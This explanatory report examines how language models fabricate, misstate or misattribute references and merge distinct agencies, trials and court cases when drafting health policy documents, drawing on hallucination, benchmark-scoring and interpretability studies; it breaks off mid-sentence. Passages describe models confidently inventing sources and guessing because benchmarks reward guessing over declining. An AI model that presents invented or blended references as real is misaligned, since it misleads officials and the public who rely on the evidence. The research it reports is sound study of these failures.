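# Fabricated citations and conflated entities in health policy documents written with language models

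## What the errors are and why health policy is exposed to them

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. Civil servants, consultants and researchers use language models to draft health policy documents. The models sometimes cite nonexistent studies, give real studies the wrong authors, or treat two agencies as one. Governments have published some of these errors. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the US health department's 2026 funding notices for teen pregnancy prevention cited studies that appear not to exist. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, published by Tech Policy Press, lists three more official publications with the same fault between May 2025 and April 2026, including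 a White House report on children's health.

### How a language model writes, and what retrieval adds

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

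The model doesn't look anything up in this loop. Whatever it learned about the medical literature in training is stored in the same parameters as its grammar, and it generates a reference the same way it generates any other sentence. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that references are also easy to imitate because their form is unusually rigid (surnames, year, title, journal).

Retrieval adds a step before the loop. Software searches the web or a database, or takes files the user uploads, and places the text in the model's input. The model's predictions can then draw on those documents, so it can copy a title from a page instead of composing one. Redbox, a UK government tool described in the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, works this way with uploaded files. However, users cannot always tell whether a search took place. *CiteAudit* (2026), a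 study of tools for checking references, found that commercial chat systems did not reliably carry out a verifiable search even when explicitly told to.

### Where these systems enter a policy document

Policy writers can use language models to scan the literature, write a first draft, compile the reference list and summarise long documents. A UK government trial gave 20,000 civil servants tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot for drafting documents, summarising emails and preparing reports, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work*. Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT and reported that they saved an average of 95 minutes when drafting or summarising long documents with it, according to McCue (2026) in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials' AI Use*. In the UK's 2025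 civil service survey, a quarter of respondents said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, as Dunton (2026) reported in *People Survey 2025*. The US health department was planning an AI pilot for staff with more advanced needs by June 2026, according to Kelley (2026) in *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*.

These figures mostly measure time saved, and none measures how often officials let a model supply a reference. Use may also be more superficial than the figures suggest. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026), a study of UK think tanks, found that analysts used the tools in limited ways, for menial tasks and dissemination, while people still did the thinking. Even this limited use could introduce false citations, because people can easily mistake compiling a reference list for a menial task.

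It is probably the riskiest of the four. The official already has a sentence and asks for a source to go with it, which reverses the usual order of work. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by removing one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asking models without web search to supply it. More than half of the answers named papers that the researchers could not find.

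Summaries carry a different risk, because the reader may never open the original. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes officials choosing between a chat window, where an analyst pastes in a single consultation response, and a script that runs an entire archive through a commercial model. The analyst using the chat window has at least had the document open, but possibly nobody has opened the documents that the script processes.

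### Load-bearing claims

In health policy, a study often supports a figure, the figure supports a recommendation, and the recommendation becomes a budget line, a funding rule or a clinical guideline. The person who signs the budget reads the recommendation and perhaps the figure, and takes the study on trust. Sometimes the law ties funding directly to evidence. Congress appropriated $101 million for teen pregnancy prevention in 2026 and reserved three quarters of the money, after administrative costs, for copying programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". Under such a rule, a programme's eligibility depends on whether a study exists and what it found.

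A load-bearing claim is a statement that, if false, would change the recommendation or decision the document supports. Suppose a county is considering sending nurses to the homes of heart failure patients after they leave hospital, at a cost of $500,000 a year. Each year 400 of these patients return to hospital within a month, and each readmission costs $5,000. The county's briefing cites a trial for the claim that home visits cut these readmissions by 30%. That would mean 120 fewer readmissions and a saving of $600,000 a year, so the briefing recommends the scheme. The scheme breaks even if visits cut readmissions by 25%. If the true effect is 20%, the saving is only $400,000, the county loses $100,000 a year, and the recommendation would change.

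The same briefing opens by remarking that heart failure is a common reason for hospital admission among older people, and gives a reference for that too. This citation is decorative. Suppose the article never existed: the arithmetic stays as it was. (An invented article is still a good reason to distrust the rest of the list.)

The two citations look alike on the page, so only someone who follows the argument can tell which one matters. A claim the argument depends on may also have no citation. The figure of 400 readmissions, for example, may have come from a colleague's email. If the real number is 300, a 30% cut saves only $450,000, and the case for the scheme fails even if the trial evidence is correct.

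### Five kinds of error

Several checks for these errors rely on identifiers, which are codes that each point to only one record. Examples are a paper's DOI or its number in PubMed (the US government's index of biomedical literature), a clinical trial's registry number, and a court case's docket number. The examples in the table are all invented and continue the county's briefing.

| Kind of error | Definition | Constructed example | What exposes it |
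|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The title matches no work that exists | The briefing cites "Nurse visits and cardiac readmission in rural counties"; nobody has written such an article | A search for the title |
| Misstated reference | The work is real, but details are wrong | A real trial appears with two invented co-authors and the DOI of a dentistry paper | Opening the identifier and comparing every field |
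| Unsupported citation | The work is real but does not say what the document cites it for | The briefing cites a real trial for the 30% cut; the trial measured only patient satisfaction | Reading the relevant passage |
| Entity conflation | The text treats two or more distinct things as one | The briefing gives the county's scheme the results of a similarly named scheme in another state | Tracing each fact to its own organisation, programme, study or case |
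| Confident error | A false statement carries no sign of doubt | "The scheme needs no change in state law"; it does | An independent source for the statement itself |

The distinctions matter because a check that catches one kind of error misses most of the others. A title search takes a minute and catches fabricated references, but it misses unsupported citations because the cited works exist. Opening the identifier is a better way to catch misstated references. Topaz and colleagues found one model giving the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. But even if the identifier leads to the right paper, that paper may not support the sentence, and checking references can't catch errors in statements that have none.

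One sentence can contain several errors. Suppose the briefing reads: "The Home Nursing Trial (Reyes, Okoro and Blum, 2022) showed that the county's Care at Home scheme cuts readmissions by 30%." The trial is real and Reyes led it, but Okoro and Blum had no part in it. It tested a different scheme, called Home Care First, and the 30% reduction held only for patients over 80. The sentence contains a misstated reference, a conflation and an unsupported citation, all stated confidently. A checker who only confirms that the trial exists will miss all three.

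Researchers define these errors differently, which matters when comparing their counts. *CiteAudit* counts a reference as hallucinated (the field's usual word for invented output) if no authoritative record matches all its essential fields, so a reference to a real paper with an invented co-author counts as hallucinated. Topaz and colleagues class that same reference as verifiable if the title matches and an identifier leads to the paper, and they score the authors separately. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and the reference contained demonstrably false details. A reference that only leaves out the authors or the venue is incomplete, which is an old and mostly harmless problem.

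Any definition leaves borderline cases. *CiteAudit* describes titles in which a related but wrong technical term replaces the correct one. Such a title matches no paper exactly, but a reader can often tell which paper it is based on. Topaz and colleagues handled near-matches by scoring each title's similarity to titles in four indexes and reviewing by hand all those that scored 0.90 or more out of 1.

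Unsupported citations have the longest history. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into nine categories, from a changed number (30% of participants in the source, 50% in the citation) to a finding about Twitter that the citing author applies to all social media. It also quotes a 2015 review of medical journals, which estimated that about a quarter of citations misreported their source and that 11.9% did so seriously. People made those errors without language models, so a health department that banned the models would still have unsupported citations in its documents.

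Most of the research is on fabricated references, which are the easiest part of a wider problem to measure. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) explains that this is because whether a scientific paper exists has an unambiguous answer. Fabricated references are not necessarily the most harmful part of the problem. In the county's briefing, citing an invented article for the opening remark costs nothing, but citing a real trial as evidence about readmissions, which it never measured, could cost $100,000 a year or more.

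### Why policy documents are more exposed than journal articles

Nobody has a good count of errors across health policy documents, partly because their sources are hard to check, so the argument here rests on how people write and check these documents. A medical article mostly cites other articles, and most of those have a DOI. A policy briefing cites a ministry's annual report, a statute as amended, a consultant's slides and a page on an agency's website that may have moved by next year. Few of these have identifiers. When a search for one of them fails, the checker cannot tell whether the document was invented or taken down. Topaz and colleagues warn that their method could misclassify a real work that no index lists. That is rare in biomedicine but would be routine for government reports.

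Similar names are a second weakness. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence writes guidelines and the National Institute for Health and Care Research funds studies, but a sentence that swaps them still sounds plausible. Court cases can be even harder to tell apart. The judge in the teen pregnancy case had to cite two earlier lawsuits from 2025, both called *Planned Parenthood of Greater New York v. HHS*. The plaintiffs dropped their challenge in No. 25-cv-1334 after the department approved their applications, but they won No. 25-cv-2453, in which the court struck down the department's policy notice. The opinion also relies on a 2020 appeal by the similarly named Planned Parenthood of Greater Washington and North Idaho. Anyone who confuses the two New York cases may report the wrong outcome, and only the docket number reliably distinguishes them.

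Health policy is also exposed because government deadlines are often short and checking comes last. Departments also buy analysis from contractors, who have their own tools. The Institute for Government quotes McKinsey's claim that its in-house model, Lilli, saves consultants up to 30% of their time on gathering and synthesising information. A department that commissions a report typically receives the finished document without the prompts or search history, and the official who signs it off may not know that a model wrote any of it.

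That official also needs to know the subject. The Institute for Government warns that wrong answers from a model often sound plausible and take domain knowledge to detect. It adds that junior officials have traditionally acquired this knowledge by gathering and synthesising evidence, work that departments now hand to the models.

Finally, most policy documents get no routine peer review. Lawyers, budget officers and press officers may read a draft without opening the studies it cites. A government that sets up a substitute for peer review can also drop it. The US health department used to select proven teen pregnancy programmes through an evidence review that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia likened to expert peer review. The department's 2026 notice for the larger group of grants does not mention that review. Peer review does let some invented references through, as Topaz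 and colleagues found in an earlier audit of published papers. But a referee works in the field and has a reason to look at the reference list, while a funding notice can go out without any such person having read it.

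## How a model composes a reference that does not exist

An invented reference usually contains real parts. Niimi (2026) examined one in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. Niimi had asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model offered an article that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV is customer lifetime value), by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. It dated the article to 2010 and placed it in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10.

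### One reference, piece by piece

The model wrote this reference from left to right, each piece influencing the next. Niimi couldn't observe that process, but a comparison with real publications suggests how the model put the reference together.

The model wrote the authors' names first. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real researchers who published together on product preferences in 2007. Their surnames appear side by side in citations of that paper, so once the model had written one, the other became a likely continuation. But the model got the initials wrong, writing P. Chitturi and B. Raghunathan.

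The model generated the year next. Because the paper doesn't exist, the four surnames don't determine a date, and any year in which people were writing about the subject would fit.

The invented title copies its first four words from a real paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", which Fader, Hardie and Lee published in 2005. It then ends with a phrase that would fit the titles of hundreds of business articles. By then the model had already written the wrong authors for the 2005 paper and couldn't go back to change them.

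The journal is also real, although the 2005 paper appeared in a different one. The volume number, 12, is plausible for 2010, since a real article from 2013 is in volume 14 of the same journal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a model can make such numbers agree. The researchers studied Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model used the same internal component it uses for sums like 36 + 59. It combined the 6 in 36 with the 9 in 1959, the year before the journal's founding, to get a year ending in 5. The correct year was 1995. When the researchers swapped in a different addition component, the prediction changed to 1998.

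The page numbers, 1–10, could belong to the opening article of any issue. Niimi did not ask for an identifier, but a model would produce one in the same way. A DOI begins with a prefix that many articles from one publisher share, which is easy to learn, and ends with a string that is often arbitrary. An invented DOI may therefore lead nowhere or to somebody else's paper.

### A hundred references from GPT-4.1

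Niimi then tested the same model on 20 computing topics, without web search. Each prompt asked for five recent papers in a fixed format, with no explanation. The model could leave a field blank if unsure, but the instructions did not allow it to say that it had no papers to suggest. Niimi checked the 100 references by hand against Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 referred to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

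Niimi expected the model to do best on papers that appear often in its training text. Outsiders can't count those appearances, so Niimi used each paper's citation count as a stand-in. For 81 of the real papers, software scored how closely the generated reference matched the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. On the fitted line, the score rises by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations, from roughly 0.53 at 100 citations to 0.94 at 10,000. A reference can score high despite serious errors, and one with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages still scored 0.80.

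Niimi also reports two thresholds. The model starts to move from composing a reference to recalling one when a paper has around 90 citations, and it reproduces records almost word for word beyond about 1,200. The lower figure comes from a fitted curve. The upper one is weaker because it is just the lowest citation count (1,248) among the near-perfect records. Passing it doesn't guarantee accurate recall. Niimi's list of errors includes a paper with 12,218 citations for which the model gave the wrong year, venue, volume and pages.

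Some parts of a reference also take more repetition than others to reproduce correctly. Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citation count rose. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers stayed unreliable even above that. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in many kinds of text, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

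Years showed no relation to citations. Niimi suggests that the model estimates a year from the period when a topic was popular. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four of the faulty records that Niimi compares with the originals are also dated 2023.

One of those four shows a different kind of failure. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other people have written surveys of the subject. GPT-4.1 credited Goodfellow's team with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in volume 66 of *Communications of the ACM*, dated 2023. The real 2020 article has more than 19,000 citations, so lack of exposure can't explain the mistake. Niimi calls this interference, in which similar records blend into one that matches none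 of them. Models can blend organisations and people too. The journal's 2020 volume was number 63, so volume 66 is correct for 2023, and a checker who only tested whether the volume and year agree would miss the error.

All of this comes from one model, one field and 100 references, so the thresholds shouldn't be applied to medicine. The general pattern has more support. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) collected 108,000 references from nine openly available models, again on computing topics. Every model did worst on authors. When asked for 15 references at once, none got more than 14% of author lists right, while the best got 40% of titles right. This conflicts with Niimi less than it seems to, because Chen and colleagues treat the author list as one field, and Niimi's model was also poor at co-authors. In the larger study, models got years right about as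 often as titles, which is another reason to suspect the prompt in Niimi's. Long lists were less accurate than short ones, with accuracy highest for the first two references in a reply and dropping sharply after that.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from the internal activity of one of the models. A classifier trained on author lists could usually tell correct lists from false ones, but it did little better than chance on titles, journals or years. Classifiers trained on the other fields showed the same pattern, so signs of an error in one field apparently don't indicate whether another is wrong.

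The researchers then identified small groups of neurons linked to errors in each field. Quadrupling the activity of the title group cut the share of correct titles from 76% to 5%. Switching the group off raised it to 83%, but that test covered only about 100 references. Switching off the year and journal groups made those fields less accurate.

### Why a well-trained model still generates false statements

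Niimi's results show which references tend to go wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would make such errors even if its training text contained no mistakes. The argument is about base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, where a model learns to match the probabilities of a large body of text.

A base model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", or by repeating its training documents. Either way it would match the language as a whole very badly. To show what happens to a model that matches it well, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. Any language model can do the easier task. One simply counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, set at one divided by the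 number of possible false statements. The test for this classifier is an even mixture of true statements from the training text and false ones picked at random. Then:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − (number of true statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ

The ratio is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by rescaling those probabilities. If the classifier misjudges 10% of statements and the last two terms add up to 1%, at least 19% of what the model generates is false.

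To prove this, suppose the classifier accepts a tenth of all false statements. The model gives each of them a probability above the threshold, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it generates. Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. A calibrated model must then spread about a tenth of its probability over statements below the threshold. The few true statements there can receive only a little of that probability, so nearly all of it goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

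The difficulty of the classification depends on the fact. Models rarely make spelling errors because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus some terms that are small when there is a lot of data and the model is well calibrated. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how often the next one will be new. The errors therefore fall mainly on facts missing from the training text, and the number of missing facts can be estimated from the facts seen once.

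Much of a reference is arbitrary. A reader could partly guess the title of a heart failure trial from its subject, but nothing about the trial predicts that the article starts on page 1147. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). The chatbots gave three different titles, all wrong, with dates from 2002 to 2007. Two also named the wrong university.

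The argument depends on a narrow definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the underlying framework defines a fact as whatever the source documents might contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. Kalai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains mistakes, including invented references already in print, and models can repeat them. Kalai and colleagues accept this and expect real error rates to exceed their bound. The bound also treats all errors alike, so a wrong page number counts as much as an invented trial.

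Kalai and colleagues dispute some researchers' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions, uses a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never hallucinate, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it would be badly calibrated as a model of language. After the first stage of training, developers can make the same trade-off by teaching a model to decline to answer.

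### Why models guess instead of declining

Developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each about the source of a different finding, and two models can each answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, a guess has a one in four chance of being right. The first model guesses every time, so it gets about 10 more correct answers and produces about 30 false references. The second model answers "I don't know" to all 40.

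| Points lost for each wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | −200 | 60 |

Under ordinary grading, the model with 30 false references scores higher, so a developer who trains for high scores will move towards it. Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence level t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 25% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points, while declining to answer earns 0.

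This argument is based on scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues do not compare models trained under the two kinds of grading, so the size of the effect is unknown. They do show that asking a model to be careful may not be enough. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Making it easy for a model to decline to cite seems to work better. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a drafting system that lets a model cite only papers the user has supplied and tells it to leave a marked gap where those papers don't cover a topic. Under these rules, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 produced 168 distinct citations, none of them fabricated. Because the system both supplied the papers and allowed gaps, we can't tell which made the difference.

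### How a familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

Models sometimes decline to answer, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of "features", units of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. After tracing which features influenced an answer, they strengthened or weakened those features in the real model to see whether the answer changed.

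The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognise the name and replied that it could find no record of him. This reply came from a group of features that the researchers label "can't answer", which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. A question about Michael Jordan activates other features, for familiar names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name and known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

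A model can give a false reference when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active and were holding back the default refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team whose name was unfamiliar to it.

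Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in other models. The paper's workshop abstract reports that adjusting these signals could make a model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that extends the work to Arabic, the mechanism operated even where the model's information was wrong, as when it placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. This suggests that the signal tracks familiarity more than accuracy.

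Lindsey and colleagues regard the features they found as only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Changing the model's answers took unusually strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Recent models still make these errors, although more reasoning before answering can reduce them. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) tested the model on 1,000 published papers. The model received each paper's details and abstract and was asked for 20 relevant references, without web search. When it reasoned little before answering, software matched 78.3% of its references to real records. When it reasoned more,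 the figure rose to 84.8%, and the share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. Some of the unmatched references may be real works that the databases lack. The test was also fairly easy, since the 1,000 papers all came from leading journals and dated from 1999 to 2021.

Reasoning can also increase fabrication when a request is hard to satisfy. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for famous journal articles on computing topics where most of the important work appears at conferences. The prompt required the models to fill in every field. With little or no reasoning, both models mostly ignored the restriction to journals and listed real conference papers and preprints. With more reasoning, they obeyed more often, but partly by altering publication details. GPT-5.2 presented conference papers as journal articles in 9% of its references,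 up from 3%, and Gemini did so in 10%, up from 4%. One reference listed a well-known conference paper with a journal, a volume and page numbers.

When the models reasoned, complete inventions rose from 15 to 30 out of 250 for Gemini and from 20 to 27 for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 increase could be chance, and that model gave more references that were fully accurate overall when it reasoned. Of the 57 papers that the two models invented while reasoning, 25 were surveys or reviews. Review titles are easy to compose because "a review" fits almost any topic. Health officials often ask for reviews and often add conditions, such as peer-reviewed work from the last five years about one region. A model working from memory may have nothing that meets all of them.

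### Which health evidence is most at risk

If models get a reference right because it is repeated in the training text, they should do worst on recent and little-known work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercial models in four fields, including biomedical research. The models produced formal references only when asked to. When the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work, 74% of the references failed verification, against 55% for "seminal and foundational" work, and all ten models did worse on recent work. Both rates are well above the 42% for the whole dataset, so the difference between them is better evidence of the effect of recency than either rate alone. More than half of the failures were probably real papers with garbled details.

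The fabrication rate also varies with how familiar the topic is. Naser cites a mental health experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

When Naser's models named real papers, the papers tended to be famous. The median real reference had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100.

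Policy evidence is often obscure and recent. The county considering home visits for heart failure patients needs to know what such visits achieve in similar places. The best source might be a neighbouring county's evaluation from last year, posted on a website and never cited. If the evaluation came out after the model's training data ends, the model can't have learned about it. Without web search, a model asked for such a study might decline, offer a well-known national trial, perhaps with details changed to fit the request, or make up a plausible local evaluation. The risk of fabrication may be higher if the request names a familiar body such as the World Health Organization, because the name could suppress the default refusal even when the model hasn't learned about the report. This is an extrapolation from Lindsey and colleagues' examples, which were people.

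The citation that an argument most depends on is therefore often the one that a model is most likely to get wrong. Many widely cited articles could support the briefing's opening remark about heart failure, so a model has a good chance of recalling a real one. Very few could report how much home visits cut readmissions in that part of the country, so a model is less likely to recall a real source for that claim.

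## How distinct organisations, people, studies and cases are merged

A language model that can't recall an evaluation of a county's home-visiting scheme may attribute a similar scheme's results to it, an error called entity conflation. Unlike an invented reference, this error can produce a false account in which every name and finding is real.

A language model can conflate entities in two ways. When it writes from memory, it may blend entities that have similar names in its training text, much as GPT-4.1 blended similar bibliographic records. When it works from retrieved documents, it may receive pages about different entities with the same name and describe those entities as one.

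### Forms that matter in health policy

The statements in this table are constructed, although the agencies are real.

| What the text merges | Example | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with similar names | A plan asks the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) to pay for a trial, which is the job of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) | Full name and remit |
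| A body and its successor | A briefing credits the UK Health Security Agency with a 2018 obesity report by Public Health England | Dates and duties |
| A pilot and the national programme | A briefing gives the programme the results of a pilot in three volunteer clinics | Place, period and number of patients |
| Two trials by one team | A team tested nurse visits and later phone calls; the briefing reports the effect of the visits under the title of the phone trial | Registry number |
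| Two versions of a guideline | A briefing quotes advice from 2018 under the title of the 2024 edition | Edition and date |
| Two court cases with a shared party | A briefing says that the plaintiffs won the case they had dropped | Docket number |

A successor body is easy to confuse with the organisation it replaced when it takes over only part of that organisation's work. When England closed Public Health England in 2021, the UK Health Security Agency took over its work on infectious disease, but a different office took over its work on obesity and smoking. A sentence that treats the new agency as the old one renamed wrongly gives it responsibility for obesity and smoking.

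Confusing a pilot with a full programme can change a budget. Suppose a pilot with 60 volunteers cut heart failure readmissions by 30%, and the national programme that followed cut them by 20% among 9,000 patients. A briefing that reports a 30% cut among 9,000 patients combines the pilot's result with the programme's sample size. The county's home visits would save money if they cut readmissions by 30%, but lose money if they cut them by 20%.

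Studies can also share an exact name. In *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) examined 144,523 AI papers whose titles begin with a short name and a colon. They found that 19.5% shared a name with at least one other paper, and 148 were called PRISM. They then searched for papers by name plus three words from the abstract. A keyword search of titles ranked the right paper first for 59.4% of papers with shared names, compared with 85.1% of comparable papers with unique names. A different search method that also covered abstracts reduced the gap from about 26 percentage points to 7. Medical trials often go by acronyms too, but the study did not cover them.

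### Blending in the model's memory

Training text contains names and the words around them, but no identifier showing whether "Munich" means the city or the film. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, faced this problem when they turned GPT-5.1's knowledge into a database. They asked the model for facts about one person, then about everything those facts mentioned, and continued until they had 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. A version that identified entities only by name would have merged 131,990 of them. The database contains, for example, 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", one per university. Health policy also has names shared by many organisations, such as "Ministry of Health".

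That figure describes a database organised by name. It doesn't measure how often GPT-5.1 confuses two entities in a sentence, and the models that Hu and colleagues used could usually tell namesakes apart when given some context. For each new name, the software gave a model the statement containing it and the five existing entries with the most similar names, along with a short description of each entry. The model could choose a match, label the entity as new or mark the case as uncertain. If the entity was new, GPT-5.1 wrote a description of it, and a second check compared the description with existing entries that had exactly the same name.

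Hu and colleagues checked samples of the results by hand. Of 100 mentions that the system had assigned to an existing entry of the same name, 98 were correct. All 100 pairs of namesakes that it had kept apart were distinct. It did worse when the names differed, wrongly merging 9 of 100. Without the second check, the system merged 5 of 100 new entities into existing ones. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) describes a follow-up tool for building such databases on a single topic. The tool has a more cautious setting, in which it offers an existing entry as a match only if the entry is similar enough to the new mention.

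Context helps separate namesakes inside a language model. As the model processes a name, it represents it as a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer using the surrounding words. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared these representations in five older open models. In the earliest layer of Llama 2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together, but by the eighth layer they had separated. For ambiguous names, the five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation.

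The models scored lower, between 0.66 and 0.8, at recognising one entity under different names, and this affected their answers. The researchers had Llama 2 7B complete sentences about where organisations had their headquarters and when they were founded, using each organisation's various names. When the names were similar, 71% of the answers agreed with the most common answer for that organisation, compared with 39% when the names were very different. The test covered 20 organisations with similar names and 20 with very different ones, so it is small, but it is a reason for caution with health agencies that have changed their names. A model may associate some facts with the old name and others with the new one, and may not recognise that both names refer to the same body.

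### Mixing documents about people with the same name

Retrieval gives the model more context, but it can also bring in details about different entities that the model then merges. Chiang and Lee (2024) tested this in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* with 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entities on average.

For each name, software retrieved the five most relevant 100-word passages from Wikipedia. The researchers estimated that these passages covered 2.2 people with that name on average. They then told a model to write a biography using only the passages and to cite them. They kept the article titles, including labels such as "swimmer", so the model had the information it needed to tell the people apart.

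Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth year is that of a swimmer and the death year is that of an American football figure with the same name. Another biography began by describing John Hemming, a historian of the Incas, but then included a school and a physics degree from two other people with his name.

Chiang and Lee counted a biography that mixed facts about several people as misleading only if a reader had no way to notice. They did not count one that covered two men called Joseph F. Smith, a church president born in 1838 and a Pennsylvania politician born in 1920, because it described them clearly enough for a reader to know they were different people.

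### How to score a paragraph made of true facts

A common way to measure accuracy is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a text into atomic facts, each carrying one piece of information, and checks them one at a time. Let A be the set of atomic facts in a text y, and let C be the source used for checking, such as Wikipedia. Let s(a, C) be 1 if C supports fact a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

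FActScore(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ s(a, C), summed over every fact a in A

|A| is the number of facts, so the score is the share of facts that the source supports. The Dick Hanley biography scores 100% because each of its facts is supported by some Wikipedia page.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups. Two facts go into the same group, Aᵢ, if a reader with no other knowledge might think they describe the same individual. The method then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page, Cᵢ:

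D-FActScore(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σᵢ Σ s(a, Cᵢ), summed over every group i and every fact a in Aᵢ

A reader would take the Dick Hanley biography to be about one man, so its facts form a single group. The swimmer's page doesn't support the date of death, and the other Hanley's page doesn't support the date of birth, so the score falls below 100% whichever page the method selects.

Three freelance fact-checkers scored 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models:

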